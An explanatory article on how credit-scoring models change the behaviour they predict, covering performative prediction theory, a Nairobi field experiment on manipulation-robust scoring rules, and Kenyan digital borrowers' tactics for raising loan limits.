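Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a public dataset of borrowers that records which of them fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Their simulated bank fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and simulated applicants changed some of their features to look safer. When sensitivity was low, retraining settled within a few rounds, but when it was high, retraining diverged. The borrowers' original records were real, but the researchers chose the sensitivity, so a lender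 cannot use the simulation to learn which side of the threshold it is on.

In the two-cost example, the lender's weight settles quickly. If the current weight is β, the lender regresses quality on the resulting balances and gets a new weight of 1/(1 + 0.1406β²). Starting from the naive weight of 1, the weight moves to 0.877, then 0.902, 0.897 and 0.898. Each update overshoots the stable weight, but the distance from it shrinks by about four-fifths per round. At the stable weight, the lender's error is 0.102, which is better than the naive 0.141 but worse than the 0.096 it could get by committing to the optimal weight.

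### When retraining never settles

If a higher score becomes worth eight times as much to every applicant, they move their balances eight times as far, and the 0.1406 in both formulas becomes 9. As the lender retrains, its weight goes from 1 to 0.10, then back up to 0.92, and eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13.

A low weight discourages gaming, so the next batch of balances looks trustworthy and the lender raises the weight. Applicants respond by gaming their balances, which become nearly useless, and the lender cuts the weight again. In the high-weight rounds, the error estimated from the training data is 0.13, but the error in use is 5.24, even if the lender immediately corrects the intercept for the average shift. Ignoring the balance would give an error of 1. A weight of 0.40 is stable, with an error of 0.60, but retraining moves the lender away from it. The optimal weight is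 one-third, with an error of 0.56.

In this example, retraining stops converging when a higher score is worth about 5.3 times as much as it was originally. The exact figure depends on the assumed costs, but the stakes can grow by more than that on a limit ladder, where a borrower whose limit rises from KSh500 to KSh5,000 has ten times as much credit to gain or lose.

Björkegren and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of cycle in a simulation with three features and 10,000 people. The first feature was the best predictor before anyone responded to the score, but also the easiest to change. A random half of the population could manipulate all three features at a tenth of the others' cost. The table shows their results alongside those of a variant from their online appendix, in which the decision-maker retrained on all past data instead of only the latest round.

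| Rule | Squared error on training data | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| First fit, on behaviour before gaming | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After 1 retraining | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After 2 retrainings | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After 3 retrainings | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| After 1,001 retrainings | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| After 1,000 retrainings on all past data | 7.98 | 7.19 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

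The errors are so large because gaming changes scores far more than real differences between people do. The first rule puts a weight of 3 on the first feature. People who find it easy to raise that feature do so by about 30 units and gain 90 points, while people who find it hard raise it by 3 units and gain 9. The quality the score is meant to predict has a standard deviation of only about 3 points. Correcting the intercept for the average gain would still leave an error of around 1,650.

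A lender that judged each version by its fit to the latest data would see nothing alarming in the first two columns of this table. The strategy-robust rule has by far the highest training error of the first few rules and the lowest error in use. But it is still not very accurate. Giving everyone the average score would produce an error of about 10, and the robust rule's error is only about a third lower. Björkegren and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate a case where manipulation can do great harm, so the simulation doesn't show how often lenders face such a case.

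Retraining on all past data dampened the cycle. The error in use fell to 10.11 after two retrainings and 8.55 after three, and eventually settled at 7.19, close to that of the robust rule. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. It proves that combining datasets from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems, and that it can make retraining converge faster than is possible with only the latest data. The drawback for a lender is that when the economy changes, as Kenya's did in 2020, the old records that stabilize the model also skew its predictions.

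The original theorem also doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters, so two networks with different parameters but identical predictions produce identical data. This assumption suits lending because borrowers respond to the limit they receive and never see the parameters.

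Responses to a model can also make the data more informative. In another simulation in the online appendix, people with better outcomes found one feature easier to change. An ordinary regression had an error of 24.62 on the training data and 20.47 in use, because the extra movement helped to distinguish these people from the rest. When people with worse outcomes found the feature easier to change, the error in use was 80.12. The original records led to the same regression in both cases, so the lender could not have used them to predict which result would occur.

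### Prices and limits that change repayment

A credit score can change how a borrower behaves even if the borrower has never heard of credit scoring. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of a bank loan to distinguish the interest rate's effect on repayment from borrowers' strategic changes to their features. When a lender predicts default and charges a higher rate, the borrower owes more, which can make default more likely.

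Suppose the vegetable seller and others like her want to borrow KSh1,000. At a charge of KSh150, 90 percent of them repay, but at KSh350 only 75 percent do. A lender that predicts 10 percent defaults charges KSh150, while one that predicts 25 percent charges KSh350. Each lender's forecast turns out to be exactly right, and retraining produces the same forecast again. If defaulters pay nothing back, the optimistic lender earns an average of KSh35 per loan and the pessimistic one KSh12.50. The pessimistic lender's model is therefore stable and accurate, but the lender earns less and more of its borrowers default.

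Limits can have the opposite effect. If a lender predicts that the seller would default on KSh5,000 and offers her KSh500 instead, she may repay easily. A model that ignores loan size would treat this as evidence that the original forecast overstated her risk. The lender then raises her limit, she falls behind, and the lender cuts the limit again.

These are examples of outcome performativity, where a prediction changes the outcome but not the features that went into it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find valid predictions in this setting, however people respond, if it is allowed to choose some predictions at random. Randomness helps when outcomes move away from the announced prediction. The paper also finds that these valid predictions are often undesirable. The pessimistic lender is a simple case, because its forecast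 is valid but both it and its borrowers would be better off with a different one.

Interest rates also affect who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity: From Policy Feedback to Self-Evolving Systems* (2026) simulates a lending market in which safer borrowers are more sensitive to cost. When the lender predicts more defaults, it raises rates. Safer borrowers then leave, and the lender trains its next model on the riskier group that remains.

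For example, a lender might have 50 safe borrowers, each with a 4 percent chance of default, and 50 risky ones, each with a 20 percent chance, for an average of 12 percent. If it charges everyone enough to cover that average risk and half the safe borrowers leave, the average rises to 14.7 percent. The lender then raises the price again, although no borrower has become more likely to default. A lender that looks only at the total default rate could easily mistake the departure of safe borrowers for gaming by those who stayed.

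### People whose repayment the lender never observes

When a lender refuses someone, it doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. Suppose a few early borrowers with short wallet histories defaulted by chance, and the lender stopped approving people like them. Retraining cannot correct the mistake, because the lender now gets repayment records only from people with longer histories. The pessimistic lender in the pricing example had an accurate forecast, but this lender can keep a false belief indefinitely.

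One remedy is to lend to some applicants without using the score. The online lender Kreditech did this, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) analysed its data on 59,593 applications for small consumer loans. The default rate in the unscored sample was 1.7 times the rate among applicants whom the lender had accepted in the normal way. A useful scorecard should produce such a gap, but the gap becomes a problem when the lender uses accepted borrowers to estimate how the scorecard will perform on all applicants.

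In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured that problem with data from the same company, by then named Monedo. One of their measures of accuracy was the chance that a scorecard ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect scorecard 1. The ordinary scorecard scored 0.798 on the randomly approved sample. Estimates based only on accepted borrowers typically missed the true figure by 0.123, a large error given that guessing already scores 0.5. When the researchers also averaged over plausible outcomes for rejected applicants, using prior estimates of their risk, the typical error fell to 0.011.

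Improving the scorecard itself was harder. Their best method inferred outcomes for a selection of rejected applicants and added them to the training data, which raised accuracy from 0.798 to 0.817. The default rate among applicants the scorecard would approve fell from 23.9 to 22.1 percent. Assuming that every rejected applicant would have defaulted reduced accuracy to 0.668. Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that lenders have more to gain from evaluating their scorecards properly than from guessing what rejected applicants would have done.

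Missing outcomes do less damage if the lender still has all the information it used to make its decisions. It can then compare accepted and rejected applicants with similar records, if there are some of each. If it made some decisions using information it no longer has, applicants who look alike in its current data may have differed in ways that mattered. Kozodoi and colleagues mention new privacy rules as one reason a lender might lose information. A loan app that once read text messages and contacts would have this problem after Google restricted what such apps may collect.

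A lender learns more about doubtful applicants by giving them a tiny first loan, and raising the limit if they repay, than by refusing them. But repaying KSh500 is weak evidence that someone would repay a loan ten times as large, and some people may repay the small loan mainly to qualify for a larger one.

### How a default affects the next application

A loan also changes the borrower's record for the next application. Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Repaying raises a borrower's score in their model and defaulting lowers it, so a loan on the same terms can help one applicant and harm another.

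Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150. The lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. Six applicants from a disadvantaged group have repayment chances of 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 30 percent, and the lender approves the safest first.

| Loans made | Expected total change in the group's scores | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
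| 1 | +52.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | +82.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | +90 | 0.6 |
| 4 | +75 | 0 |
| 5 | +37.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | −45 | −2.8 |

A lender that maximizes profit makes two loans. A third would slightly reduce its profit but raise the group's overall score. A fourth borrower would lose points on average, and with six loans the group's overall score would end up lower than if nobody had borrowed. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for this rise and fall in the group's score as the number of loans increases.

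They used it to examine two fairness rules. One requires equal approval rates across groups, and the other requires this only among people who would repay. Either rule can help a disadvantaged group by making the lender approve more of its members, but either can also push lending past the point where it helps. If the lender had to match an approval rate of five in six from a better-off group, the applicants in the table would gain 37.5 points instead of 82.5. The second rule can also lead the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. Liu and colleagues instead suggest choosing the loans that raise the group's scores most while limiting the lender's loss of profit. If the lender could give up 0.2 units of profit in this example, it would make three loans.

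They also proved that a lender that only maximizes profit cannot lower a group's average score if every loan with a positive expected profit is also expected to raise the borrower's score. They defend this assumption by noting that a bank loses the whole loan in a default but earns only interest if the borrower repays.

That defence is weaker for digital credit. Late fees, pressure on borrowers and automatic deductions from the wallet can reduce what a lender loses, while a credit bureau listing over a debt of less than KSh500 can cut a person off from other lenders. If the lender in the example lost only 1.5 units on a default, it would profit from anyone with a repayment chance above 60 percent. Borrowers' scores rise on average only if that chance is above 67 percent, so lending to people between those figures would be profitable but would typically lower their scores.

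Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on US credit-score data from 2003, but they assumed how much each repayment or default would change a score. Their model also covers only one round of lending and treats refusal as having no effect on the applicant. *FairSense* (2025) simulates longer sequences. In its lending example, a system first approves two groups at equal rates. The group with lower initial scores defaults more often, so its scores fall and the system becomes less fair over time. The size of the default penalty and the approval threshold both affect how fast this happens, and the lender usually controls only the threshold.

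*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) drops the assumption that the lender knows how its decisions affect people later. Its method learns from follow-up data on borrowers, such as their savings rate or debt relative to income two years after the decision, and can then guarantee with high confidence that a new model meets a chosen standard for those outcomes. A lender could use it to target something closer to borrowers' welfare than repayment is. However, the lender would have to follow borrowers long enough to observe these outcomes, and a lender making loans of 7 to 30 days has little commercial reason to do so.

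### Attempts to measure the feedback

The theory would be more useful to a lender that knew how sensitive its own data were to its model. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) proposes estimating this by comparing the distribution of applicants' features before and after a model comes into use. The method assumes that people weigh the benefit of a more favorable prediction against the cost of changing their features, and it estimates the costs that would explain the shift. The researchers tested it on the same credit dataset that Perdomo and colleagues had used, with simulated applicants who behaved as the method assumes. The test therefore shows that the method can recover costs when its assumptions hold, but not that real borrowers behave that way.

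*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) also starts from real credit records and simulates the response, this time by letting the model affect who defaults. When the effect was weak, ordinary training did about as well as a method designed for the feedback, but it fell behind as the effect grew stronger. When the effect was very strong, the specialized method reached up to 100 percent accuracy, because the simulated model's influence had made people's outcomes certain. Near-perfect accuracy could therefore mean either that a lender had learned to predict borrowers or that its decisions were determining what happened to them.

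*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) takes an example from outside lending, Germany's public employment service. If a model predicts that someone will be unemployed for a long time, the service is more likely to offer that person training, and effective training then makes the prediction wrong. The paper derives limits on how far a model's performance on a sample can differ from its performance on the population when its predictions change the sample or the population, and illustrates them with real data from the service. These limits show how badly a model might generalize, but they don't estimate how much the predictions actually changed people's lives.

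A lender whose model weights change after retraining also has to decide whether borrowers responded or the sample just differed by chance. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for models that change their own data. It also shows how to make the estimates more precise by combining a small set of records with known outcomes and a much larger set with predicted ones. Digital lenders often have such data, since they have features for every applicant long before they know who repaid.

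For organizations without such estimates, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers a matrix that classifies models by how strongly they might change their environment and how serious the consequences would be. Someone still has to judge where a lender belongs in it. A lender could measure borrowers' responses more directly by randomly assigning people different scoring rules and comparing their behavior, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Nairobi with cash rewards instead of loans.

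## A field experiment in Nairobi on gaming phone-based scores

Björkegren and colleagues paid people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones. They measured how much each feature of phone use changed and how much people differed in their ability to change it. They used the results to build strategy-robust rules, which are designed to work even when people game them, and compared these with ordinary rules on people who could earn money by gaming the rules. As far as the researchers know, nobody had tested such rules under real manipulation before.

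The researchers developed the method before they had the data. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of the paper, dates the start of the experiment's design to 2017. The July 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, dates the first draft to November 2018, and the experiment ended in January 2020. The researchers also registered a plan for the design and analysis, so readers can see where they later departed from it. The newest documents are an October 2025 draft and an August 2026 online appendix on the American Economic Association's website.

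### The app and its weekly challenges

The Busara Center for Behavioral Economics, a research organization in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to its office. Its staff helped them install an app called Smart Sensing and explained what data it would collect. Like a lending app, it ran in the background, recording calls, texts, app use, location, battery level and wifi connections. The researchers computed more than 1,000 features from these records. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants cash instead. Average weekly payouts were similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time, a little under five dollars.

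Every Wednesday the app invited participants to accept a new challenge. They saw its terms only after accepting, so they couldn't turn it down because it looked unprofitable, although some may have lost interest later and failed to upload their data. Each challenge ran until the following Tuesday, and Busara sent the earnings by mobile money the next day.

The training data came from the first 19 weeks, when the researchers randomly assigned participants either a flat payment, which gave them no reason to change their behaviour, or a payment for one particular behaviour. One such payment was KSh12 for each incoming call, up to KSh250. The researchers also randomized the rate and occasionally made it negative, so that a participant lost money with each call or text. Everyone started with a flat-payment week.

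From November 2019, participants could instead earn money by being classified as a particular type of person. One challenge offered up to KSh1,000, then worth about ten US dollars, if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Others rewarded people for being classified as intelligent (defined as scoring above the median on a test of non-verbal reasoning), married or skilled with technology. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, and whether participants could see it. All participants knew the target and the possible reward. Those who could see the rule also got the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how much different numbers of calls and texts would earn.

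Sending fewer texts for a week does not raise anyone's income, so these responses were almost entirely gaming. Loan records are harder to interpret because they can reflect both gaming and improvement. But an experiment with fixed targets cannot show whether a scoring rule encourages improvement.

### How the researchers measured manipulation costs

The researchers assumed the same cost function as in the two-cost example, so someone with manipulation cost c who earns β per unit moves a feature by β/c. If they know what they paid per unit and can see how far people moved the feature, they can work out c.

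The researchers first estimated each person's natural level of each behaviour from the flat-payment weeks, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same week. They then measured how far people moved from those levels when the app paid them. Suppose paying one cent per text leads the average person to send 29 more texts a week. The cost is then 1/29, or about 0.035 cents per text squared. Random assignment ensured that people who were about to text more anyway were no more likely to be paid for texting.

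Finally, the researchers allowed for differences between people by dividing the average difficulty of changing each behaviour by a person's gaming ability, γ, so someone with γ = 2 changes every behaviour twice as much as someone with γ = 1. They let γ depend partly on how good people said they were with technology. They estimated the rest from whether each person's behaviour in the paid weeks had changed more or less than predicted, then shrank these estimates heavily because a few weeks of phone use give a noisy measure of ability.

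The table lists some of the 64 estimated costs. The last column shows the weekly response the model predicts from someone with γ = 1 who earns one cent per action, calculated from β/c.

| Behaviour | Cost (cents per action squared) | Extra actions per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
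| Person called in working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| Person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Time the phone is plugged in to charge | 9.39 | 0.11 |
| Day on which a WhatsApp-related app is used | 35.44 | 0.03 |

The results are mostly unsurprising. Texts are cheap, so people can send many more of them, and getting someone else to call takes more effort than making a call. Hearing from more people is much harder than exchanging more texts with the same ones. Features that describe a pattern, such as day-to-day variation in the number of texts, also tended to be harder to change than simple counts.

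The estimated costs span almost 13 orders of magnitude. The highest, 184 billion, is for spending an extra percentage point of one's time within half a kilometre of the Busara office. The units differ between behaviours, with some costs given per text and others per second or per percentage point. The estimation method also included a penalty that raised the estimates when the data showed little response. A cost in the billions is therefore best taken to mean that the researchers could not detect a response to the payments offered, and a larger reward might still have produced one.

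Even the costs at the lower end are imprecise. In a simpler comparison without the cost model, Björkegren and colleagues found that each cent of reward produced 24.5 more texts but only 0.5 more people called in working hours, a 49-fold difference. The standard errors are 16.1 and 0.28, so neither figure would be statistically significant by itself, and the true ratio could be far from 49. Still, participants clearly responded to payment, since a joint test across behaviours rejected the possibility of no response (p < 0.001).

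Paying people to change one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps asking their contacts to ring them. In principle, a lender could use such links to detect gaming. But only 5.4 percent of these cross-effects were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, so the researchers set all of them to zero in their cost model.

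People who rated their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. People differed much more in ways the survey questions did not explain. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could manipulate a feature twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

### From costs to a strategy-robust rule

The researchers next had to choose the weights in each rule. They gave every participant a target payment, y, between KSh0 and KSh1,000. For income, anyone at or above the 90th percentile had a target of KSh1,000, and everyone else had a proportionally lower one. For a yes-or-no trait, such as being married, the target was KSh1,000 or nothing. With a single feature, the strategy-robust estimator chooses the intercept α and the weight β that minimize the average of

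(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²,

where x is the person's natural level and γβ/c is the predicted response to the rule. A standard regression minimizes the same expression without the γβ/c term.

To evaluate each candidate set of weights, a computer predicts how every person in the training data would respond, calculates the resulting scores and compares them with the targets. It repeats this with random draws of gaming ability, because the rule has to work when each person's ability to game it is unknown.

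Both the standard and the robust rules also included a LASSO penalty, which discourages large weights and drops features that add little. The researchers set the penalty to limit each rule to at most three features, partly so that participants could read the disclosed rules on a small screen.

The standard income rule started at KSh301. It added KSh0.625 for each call made and KSh0.065 for each text received, and subtracted KSh0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule still added KSh0.542 for each call made, but subtracted only KSh0.107 for each text sent. It dropped texts received and subtracted KSh0.121 for each text exchanged in the evening, which the researchers had found somewhat harder to manipulate. These changes fit Frankel and Kartik's theory, since calls cost about 14 times as much to change as texts.

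The weights also show how little users could gain by gaming the income rule. Ten extra calls earned about KSh6. Someone who changed nothing else would have needed more than 1,100 extra calls in a week to get from the starting payment to the advertised maximum. The weights were small because phone use predicted income very poorly, explaining under 3 percent of the variation (R² = 0.026). Paying everyone the average would have increased the typical error by only about 5 cents, from $3.57. The researchers attribute the poor prediction to observing a small, fairly homogeneous group of users for only a short time.

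### How people responded to rules they could not see

When participants tried to look like high earners without seeing the rule, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although the standard rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Participants who could see the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts a week than in flat-payment weeks. None of these changes was statistically significant, because few participants received the income challenge in any one version.

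The same contrast appeared across all the targets. Under hidden rules, 61 percent of the estimated responses went against the incentive, and 21 percent did so by a statistically significant amount. When the rules were disclosed, about three-quarters of responses followed the incentive, and only 3.5 percent went against it by a statistically significant amount.

If participants had guessed independently when the rules were hidden, their mistakes should mostly have cancelled out. The many significant responses in the wrong direction suggest that people shared mistaken ideas, for example about how a rich person uses a phone. Applicants with such beliefs may spend effort making themselves look worse. This drawback of secrecy differs from those in the theoretical models, where applicants either know nothing about a feature's role or understand it roughly correctly.

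### The measured cost of disclosure

Björkegren and colleagues measured each rule's error as the typical gap between the payment it produced and the target payment, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap. The table shows the results across all targets.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody changed behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted error if disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
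| Measured error when hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Measured error when disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Before anyone responded, the standard rule was expected to be 8 cents more accurate than the robust one, which gives up some accuracy to guard against manipulation. Once participants could see the rules, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). It also paid out less, an average of $3.54 per person compared with $3.96. The robust rule did slightly better even when hidden, although that difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.089).

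Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). For a decision-maker switching from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one, error would have risen by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points), a 59 percent smaller increase (standard error 18.7 points). The 9.3 percent figure combines the effect of disclosure with that of changing the rule. For a decision-maker already using a hidden robust rule, disclosure alone increased the error from $3.71 to $4.13, or about 11 percent.

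The income challenge alone provides little evidence that the robust rule works better. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was $3.48 and the standard rule's was $3.68, but each figure is based on fewer than 100 weekly observations and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.495). The case for the method therefore depends on combining the targets, and the way the researchers chose those targets probably favoured it. They originally planned to choose targets that were easy to explain and reasonably predictable, but later added a requirement that the standard and robust rules differ enough to be worth comparing. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets that are especially sensitive to manipulation.

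Half of the eight targets also measured phone activity itself. One was the number of texts a person sent in the first week of the study, and the index of a person's friends counted the people they called and texted that week. A rule that predicts texting will rely on texts, which are the easiest behaviour to change. The model predicted that disclosure would add only 13 cents to the error of the standard income rule but more than $4 to the average error across all targets, so most of the predicted increase must have come from other targets. Repayment is less directly tied to phone use, so a lender might see a smaller difference between the rules.

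Some participants had already practised the behaviour that a rule rewarded. For example, the app might have paid someone for sending texts during the first 19 weeks, and that person might later have faced a rule based on texts. The researchers repeated their analysis without such cases. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule still had a lower error than the standard rule, $4.11 compared with $4.68. But in this smaller sample the standard rule had a higher error when hidden, $5.12, so there was no sign that disclosure made it less accurate. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of $0.45, much larger than in the full sample, and may just be noise. Still, the evidence that robust rules do better than standard ones under disclosure is firmer than the estimate that disclosure makes a standard rule perform 23 percent worse.

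### What the cost model got right

The model predicted that the error of a disclosed robust rule would be 36 cents higher than that of a standard rule facing unchanged behaviour, close to the 35-cent increase that the researchers measured over a hidden standard rule. But it predicted that disclosing the standard rule would add $4.12 to the error, nearly five times the 86 cents they measured.

The method still worked despite this exaggeration. The estimator only has to avoid rules that people can easily game, and Björkegren and colleagues conclude that it may not need precise cost estimates to do so. The cost model was better at ranking rules than at predicting their exact errors. Assuming that people would not change their behaviour gave a good ranking of hidden rules but a poor ranking of disclosed ones, which the cost model ranked much better.

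The method's success depended on how much variation in gaming ability the researchers built into the model. If they left out the variation that the survey questions could not explain, the model ranked disclosed rules no better than assuming that behaviour would not change. It also performed badly with too much variation. The researchers had no data for setting this amount in the first tests, so they picked a value that made the robust rules noticeably different from the standard ones in simulations. They then monitored performance and kept that value in all but one week. A lender using this method would also have to choose a value, and would probably need to disclose a few rules to some applicants to find a suitable one.

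The rules that participants faced also contained errors. Until 21 January 2020, the researchers' code put one term in the wrong place when calculating the distribution of gaming ability. After the experiment, they also discovered that their cost estimates came from a search that had stopped at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution. According to the final model, the median robust rule they used still achieved 90 percent of the predicted gain from the best possible one. The documents are inconsistent about the coding error, because the formula identified as mistaken in the 2026 appendix is equivalent to the one in the 2025 draft. The measured comparison does not depend on which formula is right, because it uses the payments that the rules actually produced. The errors affect only how well those rules represent the method.

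A power outage and a flaw in the app stopped many participants from uploading data during the first two weeks of the final phase, and a server failure made one week of data from January unusable. The researchers extended the phase by four weeks to compensate.

### Simpler ways to limit gaming

A lender might prefer to drop the features that people can easily change rather than run a 19-week experiment. The researchers simulated this for income and intelligence by limiting a standard rule to the half of behaviours that were hardest to manipulate, and then to the hardest quarter. They also built robust rules from people's survey guesses about how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. The table shows the predicted error of each rule if it were disclosed.

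| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Standard, hardest half of behaviours only | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Standard, hardest quarter only | $3.615 | $4.999 |
| Robust, with costs from the survey | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Robust, with measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, dropping the half of behaviours that were easier to game achieved 96 percent of the robust rule's gain. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than doing nothing, because it removed useful information along with the risk of gaming, though all the differences for intelligence are tiny. Every figure in this table comes from the experimental cost model, which had overstated the damage to standard rules, so the real gains could be smaller.

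The simpler approach worked for income, but the researchers knew which behaviours to drop because they had already measured how hard each one was to manipulate. A lender relying on intuition might drop the wrong ones.

The survey is a rough test of that intuition. Its 171 respondents were 158 online workers and 13 people with relevant expertise, such as economists and Busara staff who had not worked on the project. One question described a person who normally sends 55 texts a week and asked how many they would send if each one earned two cents. The experimental estimate implies about 57 more texts. The researchers offered payments or a prize for accurate predictions, but the correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30.

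Respondents especially underestimated how much behaviours differ in how hard they are to change. Among the seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, they guessed that the hardest was about one and a half times as hard to change as the easiest, but the measured ratio was about 100. One online worker expected that if the app paid people by the second, they would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. In Nairobi, paying people to increase the average length of their calls had almost no measurable effect.

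For the income rule, even these poor guesses achieved about four-fifths of the predicted gain from using measured costs, but they did not improve the intelligence rule. A lender might therefore start with guesses and run experiments on the few features that matter most to its score. Retraining was less reliable. In simulations using the measured costs, it came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

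### From cash rewards to credit limits

Gaming could be more extensive in lending than in this experiment, because borrowers have more to gain from a higher score. The experiment offered a one-off payment, usually of three or four dollars, and participants could collect most of it without doing anything. A higher credit limit lasts longer than a week and can lead to larger limits later. If phone records also predict repayment better than they predicted income here, a lender will put larger weights on them, which makes each additional call or transfer more valuable to the borrower.

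On the other hand, participants risked nothing by gaming. A borrower who raises a loan limit and uses it has to repay a larger loan with fees, which may discourage some people. Real scores can also combine hundreds of features, which makes them harder to understand than a three-feature rule. The experiment did not test whether people could game such scores, or whether the strategy-robust estimator would still work when applicants understood only part of the rule.

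The hidden-rule results are probably the least representative of lending. Each challenge lasted a week, and participants learned how well they had done only when they were paid. Someone who uses M-Shwari or Fuliza for years sees their credit limit rise, freeze or fall many times and can compare it with the limits of friends and relatives, so they have much more opportunity to correct mistaken ideas about the score.

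## What borrowers say they do to raise their limits

The fullest account of how Kenyans try to raise their limits is *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), which the consultancy MicroSave produced for two groups that promote responsible lending. Its researchers interviewed 50 digital credit users and 15 lender employees, credit bureau employees and market experts, and watched 21 active borrowers try out loan products. Nearly half of the 50 users ran a business, and about 60 percent had taken at least two loans in the previous year.

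Most of these borrowers started with a limit below ten dollars, which many considered too little to be useful. They generally knew how to raise it, because lenders kept telling them in marketing messages. Most borrowed regularly and repaid early. Some users of M-Shwari and KCB M-Pesa also saved more and made more M-Pesa transactions. Young people in particular took part in promotions that rewarded them for referring friends.

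MicroSave calls all of this gaming the system, but that term is too broad, because a borrower who repays early at the lender's suggestion may just be a good customer.

### Repayers, jugglers and defaulters

MicroSave divides regular borrowers into three types, based on an earlier study in Nairobi and Meru that it described in *Give Us Some Credit*. Repayers pay on time, borrow mainly for business and understand that repaying raises their limit. Jugglers have several loans at once, pay the traditional ones first and find enough money to avoid defaulting on the digital ones. Defaulters rely almost entirely on digital credit, use several lenders, ignore reminders and don't understand the consequences of a bad credit-bureau record.

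Some borrowers take a loan from one app to repay another, and for as long as they keep this up, each lender may see them as reliable customers. Many Kenyans told Donovan and Park they did this (*Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah*, 2019). One young man in Meru, whose salary didn't cover his rent and his obligations to relatives, had moved between five apps. He eventually deleted them so that their offers would stop tempting him. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Tech Startups Are Flooding Kenya With Apps Offering High Interest Loans* describes a substitute teacher and taxi driver in Nairobi who borrows from and repays at least five apps every month.

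A borrower can also fit more than one type. MicroSave labels both a farmer and a cleaner "Juggler—Repayer". A student it labels a defaulter fell more than two months behind on a loan, then repaid it with her parents' help, so her repayment record reflects their money as much as her own.

### Gaming, improvement or neither

The table sorts the tactics by whether they change only the borrower's record or also the borrower's ability to repay. The interview studies don't measure how much any tactic raises a limit, so the last column lists weaker evidence.

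| Tactic | Classification | Evidence that it raises limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saving regularly with the lender | Improvement if the money stays there, gaming if the borrower withdraws it once the limit rises | Safaricom lists savings as an input for M-Shwari |
| Moving existing savings into the wallet | Gaming in the strict sense, but it may show the lender real savings | One farmer's limit rose, but she also borrowed and repaid often |
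| Putting more money through M-Pesa | Unclear without knowing where the money comes from | Safaricom lists M-Pesa use as an input |
| Borrowing often | Gaming if the borrower has no use for the money | Borrowers say it works, and lenders raise limits after repayment |
| Repaying early | Unclear | Borrowers say it works, but repaying on time might work as well |
| Repaying one lender with a loan from another | Gaming | It keeps the record clean at the lender that gets repaid |
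| Referring friends | Gaming | Lenders offer rewards for it, and young borrowers say it raises limits |

Naomi, a 47-year-old farmer in Kiambu county, grows tea and runs a small grocery shop. Her first M-Shwari loan was $5, and her limit later reached $20. She regularly deposits her savings from a chama, an informal savings group, in her M-Pesa wallet, hoping to raise her limit.

If Naomi is only moving money she had already saved, the deposits don't make her better able to repay. But the lender can now see savings she really has, so its score may become more accurate. The risk is that the lender can't tell her deposits from those of someone holding money for other people.

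Early repayment is just as hard to classify. KCB M-Pesa has run promotions that charge no interest on loans repaid the same day, and one borrower said, "This encourages me to borrow more and repay early." A borrower can repay such a loan with the same money they were lent, so the lender learns almost nothing about their income. Donovan and Park (2022) report in *Knowledge/Seizure* that many of M-Shwari's first users were market women who borrowed in the early morning to buy stock and repaid at night. Their same-day repayment was good evidence of a working business.

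### Whether the tactics work

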